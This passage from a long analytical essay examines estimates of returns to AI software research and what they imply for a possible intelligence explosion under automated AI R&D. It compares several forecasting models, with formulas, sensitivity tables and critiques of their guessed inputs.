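| Compute for experiments stops growing | × 0.75 | 3 |
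| The scale of hardware stops growing | × 9/16 | 1.7 |
| Returns get worse before full automation | − 0.5 | 1.2 |

The third adjustment is Davidson and Houlden's version of the compute discount. It is milder than the halving that their own labour weight of 0.5 would suggest, and much milder than Ho and Whitfill's discount. Its exact size is a judgement, but they defend a mild discount by arguing that labs were never able to run more frontier-scale experiments anyway, and that post-training research depends less on large experiments.

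The fourth adjustment is for gains that depend on growing scale. While hardware was growing, researchers could find easy improvements at each new scale, which they can't do with fixed hardware. Davidson and Houlden compare two doubling times for image recognition, 16 months with performance held fixed and nine months from a statistical fit. They attribute the difference to growing scale and multiply r by 9/16, although the studies behind the two figures also differ in method and period.

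For the last adjustment, they assume that software can improve by another ten orders of magnitude before reaching its limits, and that r falls linearly to zero over that range. They expect about three orders of magnitude of improvement by 2030, which reduces the 1.7 by 30%. They call the distance to the limits a massive uncertainty, and say that returns could worsen much sooner or hold up until software is close to its limits.

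The range of 0.4 to 3.6 comes from dividing and multiplying 1.2 by three. Davidson and Houlden spread probability evenly across this range on a logarithmic scale, which gives a 58% chance that r is above 1. The width of the range is also a judgement, not a statistical result.

Reasonable changes to a single step can move the median across the threshold. Using 1.7 instead of 2 for smarter researchers gives a median of 1.02, and using 2.5 gives 1.5. Leaving out the gains after pretraining gives 0.83. Replacing the mild compute discount with Ho and Whitfill's gives 0.53.

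As a check, Davidson and Houlden estimate r for inference efficiency alone, without counting smarter AI. If developers keep model size and training text in the best proportion, a fourfold gain in training efficiency at least halves the compute needed to run a model of the same quality. This could halve the 1.4, but they reduce it only to about 1. They then raise it to between 1 and 2 to account for techniques such as distillation and lower numerical precision. They don't apply the last three adjustments to this figure. Doing so would reduce it to between 0.3 and 0.6.

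### Two other estimates

Eth and Davidson judged that the efficiency of language models doubles about every six months. They chose this value because it lies between estimates of eight months for training efficiency and just under four for the cost of running a model. The training estimate leaves out post-training, while the running-cost estimate includes cheaper hardware and lower profit margins. Tadepalli lists Eth and Davidson's range for r as 1 to 4, based on growth ratios in several domains. Unlike Davidson and Houlden's range, it doesn't include a numerical discount for fixed compute.

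Greenblatt's estimate used rough figures for language models. Efficiency improved about 3.5-fold a year and hardware grew fourfold. The number of researchers, adjusted for quality, doubled each year, which Greenblatt counted as the same staff working 1.6 times as fast. With labour's weight at 0.6, the historical return is

ln 3.5 / (0.4 ln 4 + 0.6 ln 1.6) = 1.5

and the labour-only return is 0.6 times this, or 0.9. Greenblatt's first calculation contained an error, and this is another forum commenter's corrected version. If efficiency grew fourfold a year instead, the labour-only return would be 0.99.

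Greenblatt first assumed that doubling training efficiency roughly doubles the available AI labour, but later accepted Davidson's argument that it comes closer to doubling that labour twice. This raises the labour-only return to about 1.8. Greenblatt's probability that a software-only explosion is feasible rose from 50% to about 60%, close to Davidson and Houlden's 58%.

The agreement is weaker evidence than it seems. Greenblatt uses faster progress and a larger compute discount than Davidson and Houlden, and makes no cut for fixed hardware scale. Applying Davidson and Houlden's last two adjustments to 1.8 would give 0.7. Both estimates also rely on the same argument about smarter researchers, so they are not independent.

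### A condition based on capability

Cunningham and colleagues avoid converting intelligence into numbers of researchers. They follow the feedback loop in three steps and multiply the strength of each:

return to research × response of research effort to capability × response of capability to efficiency > 1

The first factor, the historical r, is set at 1. The third is 6.5, the number of points Epoch AI's capabilities index gains for each natural-log unit of effective compute. With these values, the loop sustains itself if each extra point on the index raises research effort by at least 1/6.5, or about 15%. For example, Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point higher than Claude Opus 4.7, so switching to it would have to make Anthropic's research about 15% more productive to meet that threshold.

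To estimate what happens in practice, they compare Claude Opus 4.8 with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which scores 16 points lower and came out in February 2025 alongside Anthropic's first coding agent. They assume that AI gave engineers no measurable help at that time. In a later survey about another model, Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic's staff reported that AI made them about four times as productive. Spread over the 16 points, that gain is ln 4 / 16, or about 9% per point. The three factors multiply to 0.56, a little over half of what a self-sustaining acceleration requires.

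The 9% is probably too high for that period. Cunningham and colleagues think the staff overestimated the benefit, and labour is only one input to research. With a labour weight of one third, making researchers four times as productive raises total research effort only 1.6-fold, or 2.9% per point. But the 9% is also an average over a period that began when AI was barely useful for research. Cunningham and colleagues expect that the effect of each new point is growing, and they don't rule out crossing the threshold soon.

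The threshold depends on r. If r is 1.9, as estimated for language models from paper counts, the threshold falls from 15% to 8%, which is below the observed 9%. The same observation can therefore count for or against an acceleration, depending on the historical estimate of r.

Cunningham and colleagues also suggest estimating the middle factor from spending. In their formula, it equals the share of research spending that goes to running AI researchers, multiplied by a number between 0.15 and 0.3 that represents how much a capability gain is worth compared with extra copies. No lab publishes this share, but for the factor to reach 15%, the share would have to be about half at the higher number and slightly over 100% at the lower.

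The 6.5 comes from comparing models trained with different amounts of compute, so using it for software assumes that better algorithms and more compute are interchangeable. If large gains need larger training runs, better software on fixed hardware will raise capability by less than the 6.5 implies, and the threshold will be higher than 15%.

### Limits to parallel research

The Jones model allows for researchers getting in each other's way, but it has no upper limit on how many can be useful at once. At λ = 0.5, a hundred times as many researchers always make progress ten times as fast, whether the lab starts with ten or ten million. Trammell (2026) argues in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* that this cannot hold for very large numbers of researchers. No matter how many engineers join a robot factory today, they won't double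 its productivity in ten minutes, because they have to find, install and test improvements in sequence.

AI research has similar limits. Some computations in a training run have to wait for earlier ones, so more chips allow more runs at once but don't necessarily shorten each run. A million AI researchers would also need to combine their results and avoid repeating each other's work.

Trammell therefore adds a quantity called parallelization technology, which covers whatever lets a group divide, coordinate and recombine its work. Anthropic's system for running teams of AI agents is one example. Effective research input is the smaller of the amount of research the lab could supply and the amount its parallelization technology can absorb.

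Suppose each doubling of efficiency doubles the supply of AI labour but raises the amount the lab can absorb by only π doublings, where π is below 1. Once absorption becomes the limit, r is effectively multiplied by π. If r was 1.5 and π is 0.8, the product is 1.2, so progress still accelerates, but more slowly. At π = 0.67 growth is steady, and below that growth slows down.

In Trammell's model, a historical r below 1 still rules out an explosion, but an r above 1 no longer guarantees one, because historical data provide little evidence about π. Trammell thinks a shortage of researchers was usually the tighter limit, so the data mostly come from periods when absorption didn't matter.

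AI could also raise this limit sharply at first. New copies start with everything the original knows, without years of training, and can share code and experiment logs. Trammell expects this to produce a large one-time jump, followed by a return to whatever pace coordination methods can sustain. One proposed test is to give larger and larger groups of agents the same problem, such as speeding up the training of a small language model, for a fixed time and see at what group size extra agents stop helping.

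Training time is a related constraint that affects the speed of an explosion more than whether it happens. If the pace of progress doubles, each new generation of AI has to finish training in half the time. Davidson and Houlden suppose that a lab uses some of its software gains to shorten training. Their rough median guess is that, without this constraint, software would need to double five times for the pace of progress to double. Shortening training takes one more doubling, for a total of six.

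### Comparison with excluding one-off gains

The table puts the main adjustments next to the effect of removing individual gains from the historical record.

| Change | Multiplies r by |
|---|---|
| Counting smarter AI researchers | 2 |
| Adding gains after pretraining | 1.45 |
| Removing the neural network's initial gain from Stockfish's growth ratio | 0.88 |
| Removing the Chinchilla correction | 0.84 |
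| Davidson and Houlden's compute discount | 0.75 |
| Fixing the scale of hardware | 0.56 |
| Ho and Whitfill's compute discount | 0.33 |
| Removing the transformer | 0.28 |

For a record like Stockfish's, how a forecaster treats one large gain matters less than almost any assumption about the automated lab. For language models, excluding the transformer's gain has about the same effect as applying the harsher compute discount. A forecaster who did both would need a historical r of about 11 to predict an explosion.

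Excluding the transformer entirely and also applying the full adjustment for fixed hardware scale would subtract some of the same gains twice. The transformer's measured gain is large mainly because training runs grew, and the hardware adjustment already removes gains of that kind.

One of the upward adjustments may also include a one-off gain. Davidson and Houlden's factor of 1.45 for post-training partly reflects OpenAI's first reasoning model, o1. If reasoning models were a single jump with no successors of similar size, that factor should not apply to future research, and without it their median would fall from 1.2 to 0.83.

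## How far forecasts move when the parameter changes

A fall in r from 1.2 to 0.83 would completely change some forecasts and barely affect others, depending mainly on whether AI or people do the research. If AI does it, each efficiency gain changes how much research goes into the next one, so an error in r compounds. While people still do most of it, a forecaster can extend past trends, and r matters much less.

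### The doubling-time formula

When AI does all the research on fixed hardware, the growth rate of efficiency is proportional to A^(λ−β), as in the derivation of the threshold at r = 1. Each doubling of A multiplies the growth rate by 2^(λ−β), so

length of the next doubling = 2^(β−λ) × length of the last one

Write q for 2^(β−λ) and T for the length of the first doubling. Progress is ten times as fast once a doubling takes a tenth as long as the first did. Adding up the doublings until then gives

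time until progress is ten times as fast = 0.9 T / (1 − q)

As r falls towards 1, q rises towards 1 and the time grows without limit. If r is 1 or less, progress never becomes ten times as fast.

For λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01, Chan and colleagues calculate an r of 1.39 and a q of 0.76. Progress becomes ten times as fast as today after 8.5 doublings, which they round up to nine, or about 17 months.

The table repeats the calculation for other values of r, keeping the first doubling at 4.5 months. Raising β and lowering λ both reduce r, but they give different dates.

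| Change in r | r | Doublings needed (λ fixed) | Months (λ fixed) | Months (β fixed) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| +15% | 1.59 | 6.4 | 13 | 12 |
| None | 1.39 | 8.5 | 17 | 17 |
| −15% | 1.18 | 16 | 30 | 35 |
| −20% | 1.11 | 24 | 45 | 55 |
| −25% | 1.04 | 62 | 112 | 148 |
| −30% | 0.97 | Never reached | Never reached | Never reached |

With λ fixed, raising r by 15% takes about four months off the forecast, while cutting r by 15% adds 13 months. Cutting r by 28% brings it down to 1.

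The last two columns differ because r doesn't determine the size of the exponents. A 15% cut in r raises β to 1.19 if λ is fixed at 1.40, or lowers λ to 1.19 if β is fixed at 1.01. Both pairs have the same ratio, but the exponents in the first pair are 18% larger, so the pace changes more with each doubling. Larger exponents make the speedup arrive sooner when r is above the threshold and make the slowdown sharper when r is below it. After a 30% cut, for example, each doubling takes 3% longer than the last with λ fixed and 2% longer with β fixed.

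The choice between changing β and changing λ matters much more for large cuts. A 72% cut, the effect of removing the transformer, would make each doubling take 4.6 times as long as the last if β absorbs the change, but only 1.5 times as long if λ does. Raising β seems more natural, since less recorded progress from the same research suggests that ideas are harder to find. The historical data can't confirm this, because they provide little information about each exponent separately.

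### Forecasts that extend past trends

Suppose one analyst finds that efficiency and research input have both tripled each year, so r is 1. A second analyst measures input differently, finds that it grew only 1.73-fold a year, and gets an r of 2. If both expect input to keep growing as it has, both will forecast that efficiency keeps tripling each year. If both expect input growth to halve on the logarithmic scale, both will forecast that efficiency growth eventually halves on that scale too. The difference in r cancels out because each analyst multiplies r by growth in the input measure they used to estimate it.

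Excluding a one-off gain, by contrast, lowers the efficiency growth that the forecaster expects from a given amount of research, and nothing in the input series offsets this. The next table shows the effect over ten years if research input and physical training compute both double every year. Efficiency then doubles 10r times, and effective compute doubles 10 + 10r times.

| r | Software gain in ten years | Gain in effective compute | Years to a million-fold gain in effective compute |
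|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 32-fold | 33,000-fold | 13.3 |
| 0.7 | 128-fold | 131,000-fold | 11.7 |
| 1.0 | 1,024-fold | 1 million-fold | 10.0 |
| 1.4 | 16,000-fold | 17 million-fold | 8.3 |
| 2.0 | 1 million-fold | 1.1 billion-fold | 6.6 |

Changing r has a very large effect on the totals but a much smaller one on the dates. Cutting r by 15%, from 1.4 to 1.19, delays the million-fold gain by about ten months in a wait of more than eight years. In the automated case, a cut of the same size nearly doubled the wait. The delay is smaller here because hardware supplies part of the growth regardless of r, and because a shortfall in software doesn't reduce later research.

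If research input stopped growing, the forecast would depend more on β than on r. Suppose efficiency is growing at a continuous rate of 1.1 a year when research input freezes. The Jones equation gives a ten-year gain of (1 + 11β)^(1/β), which is 129-fold if β is 0.3 and 12-fold if β is 1. Both values of β are compatible with an r of 1, since λ could equal β in either case. If efficiency had kept growing at the original rate, the gain would have been about 60,000-fold.

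### A model of the approach to automation

METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) covers the period in which AI takes over research gradually. Its main equation is

dS/dt = (L/(1−f))^α C^ζ S^(1−β)

S is software efficiency, L is human labour, C is computing power, and f is the share of research tasks that AI can do. People work only on the remaining tasks, so when f is 0.99, each of those tasks gets 100 times as much human labour. With α at 0.21, near the middle of its range, this raises research output only about 2.6-fold. As effective compute grows, f rises along an S-shaped curve and never quite reaches 1.

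The model's ranges are 0.8 to 1 for α + ζ and 0.3 to 1 for β. Dividing the first by the second gives returns to all inputs together between 0.8 and 3.3, with a middle value of about 1.4. The labour-only return, α/β, is much lower, with a middle value of about 0.3. By the standard of the previous section, a return that low would rule out an explosion on fixed hardware, but the median simulation still reaches 99% automation in 2032 because computing power grows.

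METR published a sensitivity analysis that varied each parameter in turn while drawing the others at random. The forecast date depended most on β and on how quickly extra capability turns into automation. With β at 0.9, the median date moved to 2034, and it moved past 2036 only when β was high and automation was slow. Moving β from the middle of its range to 0.9 lowers r by about 28%. The same reduction would put r at the threshold where progress never speeds up in the calculation by Chan and colleagues, but in METR's analysis it delays the median date by about two years.

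Labour's weight relative to compute had only a modest effect, because automation increases effective labour while the supply of chips also grows quickly.

### The takeoff model and GATE

Davidson's 2023 takeoff model uses an r of 1.25 for software and 5.2 for hardware. *AI futures timelines and takeoff model Dec 2025 update* (2025), by *AI 2027*'s forecasters, reports that with Davidson's original settings the model predicted artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that can do almost everything, in 2040. Computing power and algorithms then improved faster than Davidson had expected, and with newer data the median falls in the late 2020s or early 2030s. This shift of about ten years is an informal test of how sensitive the forecast is to the assumed rates of progress, rather than to r alone.

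*GATE* also starts from an r of 1.25 for software, but its equation uses a lower value because it measures research input in dollars, while its λ of 0.4 describes the response to research labour. *GATE* assumes that labour input rises only 0.35% for each 1% increase in spending, so the λ for spending is 0.4 × 0.35 = 0.14. Dividing this by the model's β of 0.32 gives 0.44 doublings of efficiency for each doubling of the research budget.

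The paper's parameter table lists a third value, 0.0625, as the default for λ. This looks like a misprint, since it is below the range of 0.14 to 1 printed beside it. The equation's published scaling constant, 0.0307, also supports 0.14, because it follows from that λ and the other starting values. A λ of 0.0625 would give a constant of 0.17.

Ignoring any ceilings, a tenfold increase in research input eventually raises efficiency about 18-fold if r is 1.25, 2.7-fold if it is 0.44 and 1.6-fold at the value in the table. The discount for spending makes sense when money has to attract scarce researchers. It may be too large once AI does the research, because a larger budget can then buy more chips to run more AI researchers.

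According to the *AI 2027* forecasters, *GATE* predicts artificial general intelligence in 2034 with its median parameters. Users can try their own values in the online version. The published ranges for λ and β allow an r as high as 10, so the model can represent almost any view about software returns.

### Ceilings on software

A ceiling limits how much an error in r can compound. *GATE* multiplies the growth rate that efficiency would otherwise have by

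(log S_max − log S) / (log S_max − log S_0)

where S_0 is efficiency at the start and S_max is the most that software can reach. Halfway to the ceiling on a logarithmic scale, growth is half of what it would have been.

*GATE*'s parameter table puts the ceiling at 10,000 times the efficiency of early 2025, but its text gives 100,000 times. Either value is a compromise between three very different arguments. Comparing an image classifier's training with a theoretical minimum suggests room for ten orders of magnitude (factors of ten), and comparing AI training with human learning suggests 12. The third argument is that the past decade's gain of about four orders of magnitude will repeat. The developers allow values from 50-fold to 100 million-fold.

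Adding this formula to Chan and colleagues' calculation shows how much the ceiling matters. The table gives the fastest pace progress would reach, relative to its starting pace, with λ fixed at 1.40.

| Ceiling on efficiency | Peak pace if r = 1.39 | Peak pace if r = 1.18 |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000-fold | 3.7 times | 1.3 times |
| 100,000-fold | 7.3 times | 1.7 times |
| 100 million-fold | 67 times | 4.7 times |

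With either of *GATE*'s two central ceilings, progress never becomes ten times as fast, even without a cut in r. The 15% cut reduces the peak by a factor of about 3 under the lowest ceiling and 14 under the highest. The exact value of r therefore matters less to people who expect software to reach its ceiling soon.

Forethought's simulation, by Davidson and Houlden, uses a much higher ceiling, between 6 and 16 orders of magnitude above the software that first automates AI research. They estimate that a human uses the equivalent of about 10^24 operations to learn over a lifetime. If training the first fully automated researcher takes 10^28, software can improve by four orders of magnitude before it matches the efficiency of human learning, or two to six after allowing for uncertainty. They add four to ten more for ways to improve on human learning, including using more and better data, and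 designing algorithms free of the brain's physical constraints. These additional gains initially came to as much as 14 orders of magnitude, but they reduced the total because some of the gains might overlap.

### The Forethought simulation

The simulation starts when AI replaces every researcher at a company with 30 equally capable AI systems, each thinking 30 times as fast. It uses a version of the doubling-time formula that already allows for fixed experimental compute:

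length of the next doubling = 2^(p(1/r − 1)) × length of the last one

Here r is the labour-only return, with a range of 0.4 to 3.6 and a median of 1.2. The other parameter, p, is the number of times the pace of progress doubles when the AI workforce doubles. Forethought gives it a range of 0.15 to 0.6 and a median of 0.3. At the medians, each doubling takes about 3% less time than the last. With Chan and colleagues' exponents, each doubling takes 24% less time than the last, mostly because their λ is much larger.

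The simulation also lowers r by a fixed amount with each doubling, so that r reaches zero at the ceiling. If r starts at the median of 1.2, it drops below 1 a sixth of the way there. With a ceiling 11 orders of magnitude away, progress accelerates for only the first 1.8 orders of magnitude. Starting at 2.4 extends the acceleration to 6.4 orders of magnitude, and starting at 1.02, 15% below the median, reduces it to 0.2.

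In simulation runs with randomly drawn parameters, at least three years of AI progress happen within one year in 57% of runs, and at least ten years do in 18%. Davidson and Houlden round these to 60% and 20%. For four months instead of one year, the figures are 41% and 12%. A year of progress here means a year at the recent pace, from software and computing power combined. Davidson and Houlden attribute half of that progress to software, so three years of AI progress requires six years' worth of software gains.

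The three-year result depends heavily on the initial speed-up, which is how much faster software improves as soon as AI takes over. It ranges from 2 to 32 times, with a median of 8. Before automation, software doubles every three months in the simulation's units, so an eightfold speed-up shortens the doubling time to about 11 days. If r stayed at 1, the first year would then bring 32 doublings, or four years of AI progress. With p at 0.3 and no ceiling, a constant r of 0.9 would give three years of progress in the first year, and 0.6 would give 1.6 years. A rapid burst of progress is therefore possible even if r is below the threshold. If the initial speed-up were only 2, an r of 1 would give one year of progress in the first year.

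The evidence for the speed-up is thin. Five researchers estimated how much such a workforce would speed up AI progress as a whole, with answers ranging from 2 to 20 times. The geometric mean was 5, which becomes 10 for software alone. The same researchers gave higher estimates when asked about separate sources of speed-up. A simple economic calculation gave 15. Davidson and Houlden chose 8 to be cautious, partly because weaker AI will already have found some of the easy improvements.

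Forethought published charts that vary r, the initial speed-up and the ceiling separately, and also ran two variants of the simulation. The first starts before full automation and lets AI's contribution grow gradually. It raises the median r from 1.2 to 1.7 and the ceiling by three orders of magnitude. The chance of ten years of progress in one year rises from 17% to 32%, while the chance of three years of progress in one rises only from 56% to 59%. Several assumptions changed at once, so these increases can't be attributed to r alone, but the ten-year outcome is clearly more sensitive to the changes. The second variant assumes companies use some of their software gains to shorten training runs, and its results are almost the same as the original's.

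Uncertainty about r also makes the threshold less abrupt. A lower r may switch a single run from speeding up to slowing down, but the forecast across all runs shifts gradually. Lowering the whole range of r by 15% reduces the chance that r starts above 1 from 58% to 51%, and lowering it by 30% reduces the chance to 42%.

### The AI Futures Model

In their December 2025 update, the *AI 2027* forecasters model research taste, the skill of choosing good experiments and learning from them, separately. Better software improves the AI's taste, and better taste makes each experiment more productive. If taste doubles m times for each doubling of effective compute, this loop can accelerate without more chips or better coding when m is greater than β. The model has no single value of r, but the ratio m/β plays the same role.

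*AI futures timelines and takeoff model Dec 2025 update* finds that, in the median case, each doubling of the speed-up from AI would take 20% longer than the last if taste were the only thing improving. Doublings get faster in 38% of simulations. In 17%, they shorten at least as quickly as in the median case of the earlier *AI 2027* model, where each took about 70% as long as the last. At these median rates, the tenth doubling would take about five times as long as the first in the new model and 4% as long in the old one.

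The forecasters attribute most of this change to a lower estimate of how quickly AI's research taste improves. They based that estimate on how fast AI has moved through the range of human performance on other skills. The old model's r was even cruder, because they back-calculated it from a guess about how long human researchers would need to reach one milestone.

They also broke down a five-year delay in their median date for AI that surpasses human programmers:

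- New parameter estimates added about one year.
- A smaller effect from AI's help with research before that date added about two.
- Slower growth in computing power and staff added about one.
- Including experimental compute as an input added about one.

The second item includes a correction for diminishing returns, because the old model implicitly assumed that software improvements never get harder to find (β = 0). Adding a positive β accounts for only part of the two-year shift, which also reflects lower estimates of how useful early AI would be.

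Newer versions have moved the dates earlier again. In AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Daniel Kokotajlo, one of the forecasters, moved his median date for a milestone called Automated Coder from late 2029 to mid-2028. At that milestone, a leading company would rather lay off all its software engineers than stop using AI for coding. In a later 2026 update, the AI Futures Project reported slightly shorter timelines and somewhat more confidence, because its model and evidence had improved.

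### Growing hardware and slow feedback

The threshold at r = 1 is sharp only when computing power stays fixed. If AI does all the research while hardware grows at a continuous rate g_C, the workforce grows from both better software and more chips. When r is below 1, the growth rate of software then settles at

g_A = g_C × r / (1 − r)

instead of falling towards zero. At an r of 0.5, software eventually grows as fast as hardware, and at 0.8 it grows four times as fast.

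In Chan and colleagues' calculation, the 30% cut lowered r to 0.97, and progress never became ten times as fast. Growth in computing power can reverse that result. With λ fixed and computing power growing 2.6-fold a year, as METR assumes for the next few years, progress becomes ten times as fast in about 28 months, compared with about eight or nine months without the cut. If computing power grew only 25% a year, the reduced r would limit the speedup to about fourfold. These figures assume that the number of AI workers grows in proportion to the number of chips and that experiments never hold the workers back, so the real effect is probably smaller.

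Delays have the opposite effect. The doubling-time formula treats AI progress as continuous, with each small improvement immediately helping with the next. Ord points out that each round of the feedback loop takes time, and calls this the generation time. If it can't fall below some minimum, only a finite number of rounds fit into any period, so efficiency can't become infinite however much each round adds, though it can still grow faster than exponentially.

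Suppose the first round takes two years and doubles the speed of the AI researchers, so the next takes one year, then six months, and so on. With no minimum length for a round, infinitely many rounds fit into four years. If no round can take less than a month, then after the first few years their speed doubles once a month. Ord considers a pattern like this plausible, with growth slowing further as software approaches a ceiling. During the period of steady doubling, the pace depends on the length of the shortest possible round and the gain per round.

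Delays also affect the date of the tenfold speedup. Chan and colleagues note that training runs can take three months or more. If a lab can upgrade its AI workforce only every three months, and the other assumptions of their calculation stay the same, progress becomes ten times as fast after about 27 months instead of 17. With the 15% cut in r, the delay lengthens the wait from about two and a half years to about four. A three-month delay alone therefore postpones the speedup almost as much as the cut alone does.

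*Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) treats the whole delay between an improvement and the extra research capability it produces as a separate parameter. It also allows for the possibility that an improvement in one model only partly carries over to developing the next. Ord suggests requiring leading labs to report their generation times, particularly for pretraining and reinforcement learning. Ord also warns that returns over a finite period can't show whether a process will explode, which applies to every historical estimate of r.

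### Guessed inputs

Davidson and Houlden themselves raise the objection that all these simulations produce precise-looking results, such as 57%, from inputs that are largely guesses. They say readers should take at most one significant figure seriously, and that the uncertainty about the ceiling is especially large. They defend only the broad conclusion that progress over a year could easily be more than three times as fast as today's and might be more than ten times as fast, but won't be 30 times as fast without a major change in how AI works.

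The forecasters behind the AI Futures Model also concede that many of their parameters are intuitive guesses. They reply that people who forecast without a model guess too, but keep the guesses in their heads. Writing the guesses down lets others see which ones matter and replace them. The forecasters also adjust the model's output. One of them, Eli Lifland, moved the median from late 2030 to mid-2032 to allow for mistakes in the model and possible shortages of training data.

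This is a good reason to build models, but it doesn't show that more detailed models are more accurate. METR's note criticizes the AI Futures Model for having 33 parameters, while its own model has eight. It singles out the parameter that determines whether each further doubling of AI's time horizon gets easier. Changing that parameter alone could move the AI Futures Model's forecast for fully automated coding from 2028 to 2049. The simpler model avoids this parameter, but its author built it in about 15 hours and describes its inputs as basically educated guesses too.

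A more technical objection is that Forethought draws r and p independently. Since r = p/β, a high draw for p with r unchanged implies a high β, even though doing research in parallel shouldn't make ideas harder to find. Critics might prefer to draw p and β, which describe the research process more directly. Davidson and Houlden reply that the historical evidence is mainly about the ratio r. If the evidence indicates that r is 2, anyone who raises p must also raise β to stay consistent with it.

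This reply works only if the evidence for r is good, and their r already includes several adjustments based on judgement. But sampling the exponents separately would require guessing each one, and could produce values of r that the historical record rules out.
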